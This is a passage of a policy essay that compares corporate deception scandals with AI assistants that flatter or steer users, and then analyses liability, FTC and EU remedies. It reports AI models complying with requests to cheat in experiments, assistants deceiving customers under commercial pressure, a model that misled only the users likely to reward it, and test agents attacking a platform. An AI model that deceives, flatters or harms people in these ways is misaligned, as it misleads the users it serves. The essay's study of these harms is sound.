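Thousands of Wells Fargo employees cheated to meet their sales targets. They forged signatures, opened accounts without asking, and briefly moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them count as sales. Some changed customers' phone numbers or email addresses so the customers wouldn't find out. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank* (2016), a case summary by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, cites the bank's own estimate of more than two million possibly unauthorised accounts. About 565,000 of these were credit card accounts, according to BankersOnline's *Wells Fargo sales incentives lead to $185M in CMPs*, and many of those customers paid annual fees or interest.

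Senior managers in the division had known about the cheating since 2002, when the bank fired a group of employees at a Colorado branch for it. In 2004, an internal investigator wrote that they wanted the division's head to be "constantly aware of this growing plague". By 2012, regional executives were regularly complaining to her that the targets were too high and encouraged misconduct. She kept the sales model. One colleague explained that she was "backed up against the wall due to the cross-sell metric".

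The division's leaders told the bank's board that the cause was individual misconduct. Between 2011 and 2016, the bank investigated more than 23,000 employees over their sales practices and dismissed over 5,300, nearly all of them branch staff. It did not abolish the product sales targets until 2016.

The public learned the scale of the cheating in September 2016, when Wells Fargo settled with two federal regulators and the City of Los Angeles. It paid $185 million in penalties, or about $90 for each suspect account, and agreed to compensate customers. Its market value then fell by about $7.8 billion in three sharp drops. In 2020 it paid another $3 billion, including $500 million for investors, according to the FDIC OIG's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. By then it had replaced most of its independent directors and several top executives.

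Wells Fargo admitted to collecting only "millions of dollars" in improper fees and interest, far less than these penalties. The larger benefit was an impressive growth record, which also affected some executives' pay. In February 2014, the bank announced record cross-selling for 2013, when the average rose by 0.11 products per household. Of that increase, 0.04 came from counting money-transfer accounts for the first time, and the rest from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

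### Payment protection insurance in Britain

Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's repayments after an event such as illness or redundancy. British lenders sold most of it in the 1990s and 2000s. They bundled millions of lucrative policies into loans, often without the borrower's knowledge, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog proposes June 2019 deadline for PPI claims*. Other borrowers knew about the policy but could never have claimed on it, such as a self-employed person who might have paid for redundancy cover that excluded the self-employed.

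Sellers also earned commissions that they didn't always disclose. Reichman explains in *FCA confirms deadline for PPI complaints* that undisclosed commission became a ground for complaint after a Supreme Court case, *Plevin v Paragon Personal Finance*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, reported in its *Payment protection insurance complaints deadline Progress Report* that firms upheld nearly 75% of the complaints they assessed for mis-selling and nearly 66% of those they assessed under the *Plevin* ruling.

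Customers' complaints drove the repayments, but the complaints took years to arrive. When the FCA's *Redress for payment protection insurance (PPI) mis-sales* described the affair as entering its final stages, firms had handled over 13 million complaints and paid over £16 billion. The totals eventually reached 32.4 million complaints and over £38 billion, according to the FCA.

Many of the later complaints followed a publicity campaign that warned people to complain by 29 August 2019. The FCA made eighteen firms pay for the campaign, according to its *Payment protection insurance complaints*. Customers made 3.7 million complaints in the campaign's first ten months and 8.9 million in its last fourteen. In those fourteen months, people also sent firms 46.7 million enquiries to check whether they had held a policy. It is hard for customers to punish a firm for a bad product when they don't know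 whether they bought it.

The lenders' original gain could have been larger or smaller than the £38 billion in compensation. Some of the premiums went on claims and running costs, which reduced the gain, but people who never complained left their money with the seller.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, which are harmful exhaust gases, took full effect in 2007. In the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, the company admitted that its engineers could not design a diesel that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers. Instead, they wrote software that recognised the fixed driving pattern of the official laboratory test. The software let the emission controls work fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted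 amount.

American law calls such software a defeat device. It let Volkswagen sell cars that US regulators would otherwise have banned. It had another commercial benefit in larger models, which cleaned their exhaust with a fluid from a tank. Because they used less fluid when driven on the road, these cars could have a smaller tank, more boot space and longer intervals between services.

In autumn 2006, engineers objected to the software, and their concerns reached the supervisor in charge of engine development. He approved the software at a meeting that November and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and damaging their exhaust systems. Two supervisors told the engineers to destroy the document they had used to explain the problem.

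The engineers then made the software better at recognizing the laboratory test by having it check the steering wheel's angle, since a driver doesn't turn the wheel during the test. During maintenance, Volkswagen added this feature to cars already in use and told owners that the update was an improvement. The supervisors described in the plea agreement all ranked below the company's Management Board, so the admitted facts don't establish what the board knew.

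Outsiders discovered the problem by testing cars on real roads. In 2014, a West Virginia University study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation found that two of the three vehicles tested, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit. California's regulator questioned Volkswagen for more than a year and received false explanations, until an employee defied instructions in August 2015 and revealed that the cars behaved differently in tests.

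Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. Prosecutors also credited it with about $11 billion, in present value, for compensating owners and reducing pollution. The Associated Press' *Volkswagen pleads guilty in US diesel emissions scandal* (2017) puts the earlier civil settlement at $15 billion. Even with the $11 billion figure, the total is about $26,000 for each of the 585,000 affected cars sold in the United States. At a hypothetical gain of $2,000 a car, the software would have been profitable on average only if the chance of exposure was below about 8%.

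Volkswagen dismissed six people, suspended eight and created a board position for legal compliance. The court put the company on probation for three years under an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen*.

### Amazon Prime

Amazon Prime is a subscription that offers faster delivery, video and other benefits. In 2023 it cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon knowingly led millions of people to join without realising it. For example, a large button at the checkout offered free two-day shipping, but clicking it started a trial that became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. Cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks, through a process Amazon named Iliad after Homer's long epic about the Trojan War. Amazon judged this process by how many cancellations it prevented.

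Amazon's researchers had studied mistaken sign-ups since 2016, according to the FTC. In 2018, the company tested clearer wording on some customers, found that fewer of them joined, and dropped the change. In 2019, a senior executive allowed improvements only if they could be made "while not hurting signups". In September 2020, Amazon introduced clearer pages for American customers, and subscriptions fell as expected. By December, two executives had decided to restore the old pages permanently.

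Legal pressure led Amazon to reconsider its sign-up and cancellation processes. In January 2021, one of those executives mentioned the risk of regulatory action in some countries and asked how competitors handled sign-ups and cancellations. The FTC demanded information that March, and by early May Amazon had decided to change both processes. It simplified cancellation in the United States in about April 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

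The trial began on 22 September 2025, and Amazon settled on its fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. Two executives must obey the order for three years but owe nothing personally. Consumers' Checkbook's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion in Historic FTC Settlement* explains that Amazon must also state the price and renewal terms clearly and let people cancel by the method they used to join. The company said that it and its executives had "always followed the law", according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*.

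The public can't tell how much Amazon gained, because the figures for unintended sign-ups and for the effect of clearer pages are redacted in the court papers. The complaint concerned about 35 million consumers, according to Willkie (2025), so the settlement comes to roughly $71 each, or less than five monthly fees at the 2023 price. If these consumers paid more than $71 each on average, Amazon collected more in fees than it later gave up in the settlement. Not all of those fees were profit, because serving Prime members costs money and some people who joined by mistake used the benefits.

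### Comparing the gains with the penalties

The table covers only the main payments. Wells Fargo, for example, also settled with customers, investors and state governments.

| Case | Gain from deception | Duration | How it came to light | Main penalties and compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | Millions of dollars in fees and interest; benefit of inflated growth unknown | 2002–2016 | Action by regulators and Los Angeles | $185 million in 2016 and $3 billion in 2020 |
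| PPI | Unknown | Mostly 1990s and 2000s | Customers' complaints | Over £38 billion |
| Volkswagen (US) | Unknown | 2006–2015 | Independent road tests, then an employee | $4.3 billion in penalties and about $11 billion in compensation and clean-up |
| Amazon Prime (alleged) | Unknown | At least 2016–2023 | FTC investigation | $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion for customers |

Courts and regulators usually have more reason to calculate the victims' losses than the firm's gain. Prosecutors based Volkswagen's fine on an estimated loss of $8.5 billion, after halving their original figure to allow for the risk of losing the argument in court. To calculate the gain, they would have needed to know how many diesels Volkswagen could have sold honestly, and at what price. Amazon could estimate its gain much more easily, because it had compared sign-ups on the confusing pages with sign-ups on clearer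 ones in trials.

In hindsight, Wells Fargo and Volkswagen would probably have earned more by being honest. But their managers may still have judged their own interests correctly. A Wells Fargo executive who cut the sales targets in 2005 would have reported weaker growth that year, while the penalties came more than a decade later and fell mainly on shareholders.

### How organisations avoid knowing

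Some people at Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and, according to the FTC, Amazon knew a great deal about the deception, but their organisations made that knowledge easy to ignore. At Wells Fargo, leaders set a target and left the method to others. A branch manager who told staff to sell eight products a day did not have to mention forgery, and the division's leaders could blame anyone who committed it. Volkswagen's engineers had to build a diesel that would pass the emissions test and attract buyers, but had no honest way to do both.

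The measures that companies rewarded also counted sales but not harm. An unused debit card could count towards Wells Fargo's cross-selling figure for up to four years. The bank developed a second figure that counted only products in use and found that as many as 10% of the products in the published figure had gone unused for a year. It never released the second figure, partly because executives feared that investors would ask about past sales practices.

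Amazon assessed its Prime department by the number of subscribers and a separate design department partly by how many customer frustrations it removed. The designers found that people were subscribing to Prime without meaning to, but they had no authority over the sign-up pages. When the two departments disagreed, they appealed to an executive above both, who told them to improve the pages without losing sign-ups. That instruction ruled out any change that worked, because preventing accidental subscriptions would reduce sign-ups.

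Deception also makes later honest results look like failure, because they are judged against inflated ones. Suppose a branch sells 100 products in a year, ten of them fake, and the bank asks for 5% growth, which makes the target 105. A new manager who stops the fake sales starts from 90 and needs almost 17% growth to reach the target. Wells Fargo rarely allowed for fake sales when it set the next year's targets. Amazon's staff described a similar problem in 2020. They wrote that the company had built up a "clarity debt" because it compared sign-ups from every new page with those from the confusing one.

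Managers can also obscure a pattern by treating each warning as a separate fault. Each dismissal at Wells Fargo looked like evidence that the bank enforced its rules. Yet 5,300 dismissals in about five years are hard to explain by bad character alone. A more likely cause is the sales targets, which all those employees had in common.

Finally, people tried to keep what they knew out of the record. According to the FTC, an Amazon vice-president told a programme manager who had raised the sign-up problem that it was "not appropriate to have this conversation over email". Volkswagen employees deleted files when they expected an order to preserve them. Wells Fargo's retail division gave its main regulator information in 2015 that understated the pressure on staff. This suggests that managers understood the risk of legal sanctions and tried to lower it without giving up the sales.

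An AI company could avoid knowledge in the same ways without destroying any documents. OpenAI, for example, tested HH for users' approval but not for flattery. A team rewarded for daily use would compare new models against the usage that flattery had produced, so a more candid model would look like a step backwards.

### An experiment on vague goals

A person who sets a vague goal can cause dishonesty without asking for it. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes when a machine carries out the task. Each participant had ten die rolls to report and earned one cent per point reported. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others instructed a machine to do it.

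The researchers varied how people instructed the machine. One group wrote an explicit rule for each possible roll. Another chose whether to train the machine on examples that were honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The last group set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
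| Wrote explicit rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal for a machine | about 15% |

The first study had 597 participants. A second, with 801, let people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically to those in the first. Honesty fell even among people who had to spell out the lie in a rule, which the researchers had not expected. Vague instructions therefore explain only part of the effect, although honesty fell most when people no longer had to say what the machine should do.

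Lying was the only way to increase profit in this game, so a participant who turned the dial towards profit was in effect asking for lies. A company can usually raise sales honestly, by improving the product or cutting the price, so a sales target alone is not a request to cheat. The experiment most closely resembles Wells Fargo after about 2010, when managers had good reason to think staff could not meet the targets honestly. Participants also had only a few cents at stake and no risk of punishment, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many executives would behave this way.

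In a further study, 390 participants wrote plain-language instructions for both human and AI agents. They said they asked for some cheating about a quarter of the time, but independent raters put the share at 40%. They did not ask AI agents to cheat significantly more often than human agents. In a later version, where agents reported income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, participants asked for slightly more cheating from AI agents than from human agents.

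The human and AI agents differed much more than the instructions they received. Across the two games, people obeyed only about 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four AI models obeyed about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are old by 2026 standards, so current models may refuse more often. But newer assistants also deceived customers under commercial pressure in the tests with valid claims and sponsored flights.

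Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings, and found that an explicit ban on misreporting the die, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness. A shop could give its assistant similar bans, such as never to call a refundable ticket non-refundable. But it would have to foresee each deception, and a firm that preferred not to know about the deceptions would have little reason to try.

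### How far AI assistants resemble these cases

Wells Fargo's branch staff could refuse, complain or resign, and thousands did. Employees' objections are also why so much is known about Volkswagen and Amazon. If an assistant does the selling, far fewer people see what happens to customers, so warnings have to come from the small group that tests the assistant, like the OpenAI team that thought HH was off.

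A company can record every conversation its assistant has, and Köbis and colleagues suggest that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. An investigator could search a million chats for wrongly refused refunds, but not a million conversations at a bank counter. Records only help if someone searches them, though. Millions of Wells Fargo customers' accounts contained a bank email address, a generic phone number or the address of a branch or employee, and a simple database search could have found these years before the scandal broke.

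A company can also change an assistant for everyone at once. OpenAI replaced HH in about a day, while Wells Fargo would have had to change the habits of thousands of employees. Companies can spread deception the same way, as Volkswagen did when it improved its defeat device through routine software updates. Anyone who doubted Volkswagen's figures could buy an old car and test it, but once a provider withdraws a model, outsiders may have no way to find out how it behaved.

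Volkswagen's cars were also easier to test because every car with the software cheated in much the same way, so a study of three vehicles was enough to expose the company. An assistant can treat each user differently, and the small model trained on simulated ratings misled only the people most likely to reward it. A tester who sounds sceptical might find nothing wrong with it. To detect this kind of deception, auditors would need to pose as a wide range of customers and compare the answers.

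The greatest difference from these scandals is that an AI assistant can learn to deceive without anyone telling it to. Somebody at Volkswagen had to propose the defeat device, write it and get it approved, and each step produced witnesses. If training on users' ratings makes an assistant flattering, nobody needs to have suggested it. Managers could then truthfully say they hadn't intended the behaviour, and investigators would find no meeting at which anyone had objected.

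This makes Amazon the closest precedent. On the FTC's account, its managers compared different pages, kept those that brought in more subscribers, and learned from their own researchers that some of these subscribers had never meant to join. None of this required an intention to enrol people by mistake. The decisive choice came later, when the managers had a clearer version and knew it would bring in fewer subscribers. An AI company faces the same choice once it has measured the slant in its assistant and built a more honest version that users like less.

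### Why exposed scandals are a biased sample

These four cases are well documented because someone exposed them. They were also large and lasted for years, which made them more likely to attract complaints, journalists and regulators. A small shop whose chatbot rejects valid refund claims might never attract any. The known cases therefore can't show how often companies deceive customers, or how often they get away with it.

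These scandals also make deception look more expensive than it is on average. Volkswagen's penalties and compensation came to about $26,000 a car, but if nine similar companies escaped for every one caught, the average cost would be only $2,600 a car. Companies that escape may also differ from those that are caught, for example by putting less in writing.

The pattern of ignored warnings needs the same caution, because companies that heed warnings rarely leave a public record. Suppose 100 companies learn that their sales methods mislead people, 90 fix the problem, and the other ten end up in court. Managers would have ignored warnings in every court case, even though 90 of the companies had listened. A fair estimate would include the companies that gave up the sales and stayed honest. Amazon's clearer sign-up pages of September 2020 are known mainly because the company withdrew them.

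## How liability changes the calculation

If nine in ten deceptive firms escape punishment, a court can restore the deterrent by imposing a larger penalty on the one that doesn't. The assistant in the earlier example has 10 million users, and flattering them earns its maker $10 million. Suppose the flattery also costs users $30 million, or $3 each, in bad decisions and unwanted renewals, and the firm has a one in ten chance of being sanctioned.

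### Damages when most firms escape

Ordinary damages repay what the victims lost. A firm with a 10% chance of paying $30 million expects to pay $3 million, so flattery still earns it $7 million on average. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should normally add punitive damages only when a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Their rule multiplies the harm by 1/p, where p is the chance of a sanction. The multiplier here is 10, so a firm that loses in court pays $300 million. Its expected payment rises to $30 million, and flattery loses it $20 million on average.

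In this example, any sanction above $100 million would deter the firm, so $300 million is more than necessary. But when a court multiplies the harm, it doesn't need to know what the firm gained, and firms remain free to sell products that are worth more than the harm they do.

American courts can't always apply the full multiplier. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. In the example, the punitive part is $270 million, or nine times the ordinary damages, which is just below that level. If the chance of a sanction were 1%, the punitive part would have to be 99 times the ordinary damages. The Court has said that higher ratios may be allowed when an injury is hard to detect, which might help in cases of subtle steering. But judges and juries also consider how reprehensible the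 conduct was, and mild deception rarely seems reprehensible, even when it is very hard to detect. Polinsky and Shavell point out that considering reprehensibility conflicts with the aim of deterrence.

### When a court punishes an honest firm

Larger awards make courts' mistakes more expensive for honest firms. An assistant might recommend a hotel that pays commission because it is the best one, and a court might wrongly conclude that the commission influenced the recommendation. If courts wrongly held honest firms liable in 2% of cases and ordered them to pay as much as deceptive ones, honest firms would pay an average of 2% of that award per case.

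| Sanction | Amount | Expected cost to a deceptive firm | Expected cost to an honest firm | Average effect of choosing deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine equal to the gain | $10 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | Gains $9.2 million |
| Ordinary damages | $30 million | $3 million | $0.6 million | Gains $7.6 million |
| Ten times the gain | $100 million | $10 million | $2 million | Gains $2 million |
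| Ten times the harm | $300 million | $30 million | $6 million | Loses $14 million |

Mistakes also weaken deterrence, because honesty saves a firm only the difference between the two expected costs. The sanction now has to exceed $125 million to deter deception. A sanction of ten times the harm is still large enough, but an honest assistant that earns less than $6 million is no longer worth offering. A firm might also keep its assistant but make it less useful, for example by having it refuse to recommend hotels or discuss family quarrels.

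Courts should make fewer mistakes when they can compare an AI's answer with a fixed standard, such as an airline's published refund rules. Judging whether an AI overpraised a poem is much harder. Large damages multipliers are therefore better suited to false statements about refunds than to flattery.

### Strict liability, negligence and fines based on the gain

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a firm can spend $1 million on testing and retraining to cut the chance of a $10 million harm from 20% to 5%. Under strict liability, the spending is worthwhile because it reduces the firm's expected damages by $1.5 million. Under negligence, it reduces them by $2 million, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing.

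Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide how much care was enough. It could ask whether a company ran a public test for sycophancy, but it would struggle to say how much weight the company's training should have given to users' ratings. Strict liability leaves such choices to the company, which knows more about them than a court does. It also makes the company pay for the harm that remains after careful testing, which discourages products that do more harm than good. The drawback is that a careful provider with a billion users would still have to pay for many honest mistakes.

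Neither approach suits flattery well if a court can't put a price on the harm, such as an apology that a user never made. The company's gain may be easier to estimate, because companies compare product versions in live tests. A regulator could take the extra renewals from the company's test, multiply them by the profit on each, and divide the result by the chance of a sanction.

### Why small deceptions rarely reach a court

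All of these calculations assume that somebody brings a case, but nobody hires a lawyer to recover $3. A class action could combine the claims of all 10 million users, but many consumer contracts require private arbitration and forbid customers to combine their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court upheld such a contract against customers who had paid a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free. Lawyers sometimes respond by filing thousands of separate arbitration claims at once, which can be expensive for the company, but they first have to find thousands of customers who know that the company deceived them.

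The law also tolerates puffery, which is praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to rely on. If a shop's AI assistant calls a jacket waterproof, a court can test that claim, but "you'll look wonderful in it" is an opinion, as is most flattery.

In many private claims, customers must also prove that they relied on a false statement and lost money because of it. This is difficult when an assistant steers people by emphasis. In the sponsored-book experiment, results from the search page suggest that about 22 of every 61 people who chose a promoted book after talking to a persuasive assistant would have chosen one anyway. No individual buyer could show that the assistant had changed their choice.

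The claim in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was much easier to prove. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that a traveller could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website said the discount was not available after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation.

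The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Its decision doesn't bind other courts, though few judges are likely to let a company blame its own software. Awards this small do little by themselves to deter firms. If a chatbot wrongly refuses $200 refunds and one customer in 50 wins a case, the airline pays an average of $4 for each $200 it withholds, plus legal costs.

### What the FTC can do

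The FTC can act even if no customer is willing to sue. Under the test described earlier, it must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something material to their decision. It does not have to show that any particular consumer was deceived, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) explains.

An assistant that hides a hotel's commission could well meet this test. A traveller who asks for a quiet hotel can reasonably expect the answer to depend on quietness, and would probably trust it less after learning of the payment. Flattery is a harder case because many people expect some encouragement from a chatbot, and the FTC would have to show that the praise was likely to affect a decision, such as whether to renew a subscription.

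Even if the FTC wins, it may not recover any money. For decades it obtained refunds for consumers under one section of its governing law, but in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section allows courts only to order a company to stop, not to pay. The FTC can still seek refunds by a slower route, in which it must first go through its own administrative process and then prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It can also seek penalties if a company breaks an earlier order or certain rules and statutes. Amazon had to pay a $1 billion penalty because Congress had passed a law about online subscriptions. No similar federal law covers an assistant that plays down a cheaper hotel, so the financial sanction for a first offence may be close to zero.

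In July 2026 the FTC proposed a broad view of deception by AI companies. Under its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system's answers contrary to their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The FTC was mainly concerned with political bias. Its chief example was Colorado's AI law, under which companies can be liable if customers' use of their products causes discriminatory outcomes, as PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports. In the FTC's view, federal law overrides such a state law where the two conflict.

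The reasoning seems to fit paid recommendations better than political bias. A company that trains its assistant to favour hotels that pay commission has an objective that travellers did not ask for and would not expect. Flattery may not be covered, because the FTC excludes errors that come from the limits of the technology. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency is concerned with intentional steering. A company whose model learned to flatter from users' ratings could say it never intended this, although that argument would be weaker if the company had measured the flattery and kept it.

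Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when it pursues unexpected objectives, but argues that other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual framework. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the FTC identified no deceived consumer, and that the US Constitution protects a developer's choices about answers as a form of editing. The constitutional objection is much stronger for political answers than for secret commissions, because the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech.

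### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

US state attorneys general can also enforce consumer law. Customers' arbitration agreements generally don't bind the attorneys general, who can often seek a penalty for each violation. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. The main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about its products' safety. The states also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to make them more engaged and dependent.

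Arizona makes sycophancy part of a separate deception claim. As Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, the state alleges that OpenAI hid its use of sycophancy and human-like behaviour to foster dependence. If a court accepts this theory, Arizona could win by showing that OpenAI left out something that mattered to consumers, without proving that any particular compliment was false. The states still have to prove their allegations.

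OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). The company introduced a version for teenagers in August, so the allegations may all concern events before then. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Such policies would also remove the objection that a company that gives up flattery on its own may lose users to rivals.

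In a lawsuit filed in June, Florida had already alleged that ChatGPT agrees with users to prolong conversations, because longer conversations generate more data and make people more likely to buy subscriptions, ArcaMax reports. Later that month, 42 states demanded records from OpenAI about sycophancy and how it keeps users engaged, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Such records could show whether the company ever measured how much revenue flattery brings in.

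Penalties for each violation work like a very large multiplier. California sued OpenAI in November after agents that the company was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, as well as restitution and any profits from the violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That suit is not about flattery, but the same rate would be more than 800 times the $3 loss in the example, and 40,000 violations would be enough to reach the $100 million that deters the firm. The total would depend heavily on how judges count violations. If a court counted each of the 10 million users as a violation, the penalty would be $25 billion.

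California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, lets injured users sue the operators of companion chatbots for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Mills (2026) points out in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* that users don't have to wait for a regulator to act. The minimum award makes even a small loss worth suing over. The law mainly requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine, respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, and take extra precautions with children. It does not ban flattery, and it exempts chatbots that only provide customer service, so it wouldn't help a passenger whose airline's assistant refused a refund.

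### European rules

European law covers more kinds of deception, but it also leaves gaps. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A single $3 loss is not significant, but the ban also covers harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that builds up over time, so a regulator could argue that the total loss should count.

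The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, an older law, fits mild deception better because it doesn't require significant harm. It prohibits false statements and misleading omissions that are likely to affect consumers' purchasing decisions. In coordinated cases across several EU countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries. If the chance of a 4% fine is 10%, the expected cost is 0.4% of that turnover. A slant that added 1% of that turnover to profit would still be worthwhile.

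The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software and AI systems. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for work. For example, someone who needed hospital treatment after a chatbot encouraged a delusion might have a claim if they could prove that a defect caused the illness. People can't claim for purely financial losses, such as the extra money a traveller spends when an assistant steers them to an overpriced hotel.

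### Firms that cannot pay

A firm can't pay more than its assets, however large the penalty. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause treats its liability as equal to its assets. Suppose the firm that could test its assistant for $1 million has assets of $6 million. Under strict liability, testing would cut its expected payment by $0.9 million, from $1.2 million to $0.3 million. That is less than the test costs, so the firm doesn't test, even though testing would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm. Under negligence, the firm would test, because a careful firm isn't liable and testing would therefore save it the whole $1.2 million. Shavell found that negligence generally gives such firms a stronger incentive to take care, though it too fails if their assets are small enough.

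Companies that face serious claims can also run out of money. Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, went bankrupt in October 2026. That January, it had settled five wrongful-death lawsuits in which families alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides, according to Mills.

These alleged harms were far worse than mild deception, and the lawsuits may have had nothing to do with the company's failure. But a damages multiplier has little effect on a firm that can't pay the larger award. If a company with $30 million of assets had a 10% chance of losing a $300 million case, it would expect to pay only $3 million. If flattery earned it $10 million, flattering users would still be profitable unless the chance of losing was above a third. A bankruptcy sale can also separate a product from claims against its former owner, so a new company could keep selling the same assistant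 while victims competed with other creditors for the proceeds.

One solution is to make a wealthier company share the liability. In Tsoy's model, moving liability from deployers to the provider changed only the fees. That result would not hold if the deployers could not have paid. A provider that had to cover a bankrupt shop's debts would have more reason to check the sales instructions the shop gave its assistant.

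Compulsory insurance is another possibility. Firms with few assets have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because part of the premium covers losses they would never have paid. For the firm with $6 million, that part would be 40% of the premium on a $10 million policy. If the law required the policy and the insurer could see whether the firm had tested its assistant, the insurer might charge $2 million without testing and $0.5 million with it. The firm would spend $1 million on testing to save $1.5 million on the premium. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the firm had tested, it would charge the same either way, and the firm would have no reason to test.

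In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) reached the same conclusion and warned that minimum asset requirements can keep useful small firms out of a market. Insurers of AI assistants could partly check how careful a firm is by running their own test conversations. However, liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance works better for deception a firm failed to notice than for deception it chose to keep.

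### Executives and whistleblowers

Fines on a company may not deter its managers, because other people bear much of the cost. Polinsky and Shavell argue that punitive damages often punish shareholders and customers instead of the responsible employees. Personal penalties avoid this problem. American courts sent two Volkswagen employees to prison over the defeat device. The former head of Wells Fargo's retail division paid a $17 million penalty and received three years' probation for obstructing a bank examination. But the two executives in the Amazon settlement paid nothing.

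Florida's suit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant, and so does one Texas filed in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* explains that Florida's consumer law can apply to people who directed a deceptive practice or knowingly allowed it.

If a slant would earn an executive a $500,000 bonus and the chance of a personal sanction is 10%, the sanction must cost them more than $5 million to deter them. Some executives couldn't pay that much, but they could still be banned from the industry. Personal liability could also make executives too cautious, because they would bear the whole penalty if a court made a mistake but receive only a small part of the profit from a useful product.

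Rewarding whistleblowers could make sanctions more likely rather than larger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays informants 10–30% of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. The FTC has no such programme. If rewards raised the chance of a sanction from 10% to 40%, a $25 million penalty would deter the firm as well as $100 million does now. A 20% reward would be $5 million, which might compensate the informant for a damaged career.

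Smaller, more certain penalties also do less damage when a court makes a mistake. But rewarding employees for reports only helps when a regulator can punish what they report. An engineer who proves that a model flatters its users might not have proved that anyone broke the law. Companies could also respond to these rewards by showing test results to fewer people or running fewer tests.

### Whether penalties for knowing discourage testing

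A company has reason to avoid testing if the law punishes knowledge much more heavily than ignorance. Suppose a slant earns $10 million, and the chance of a sanction is 10%. The penalty is $200 million if the company knew about the slant and $50 million if it didn't. A company that doesn't test earns an average of $5 million after penalties. A company that tests must either remove the slant and earn nothing from it, or keep it and lose an average of $10 million.

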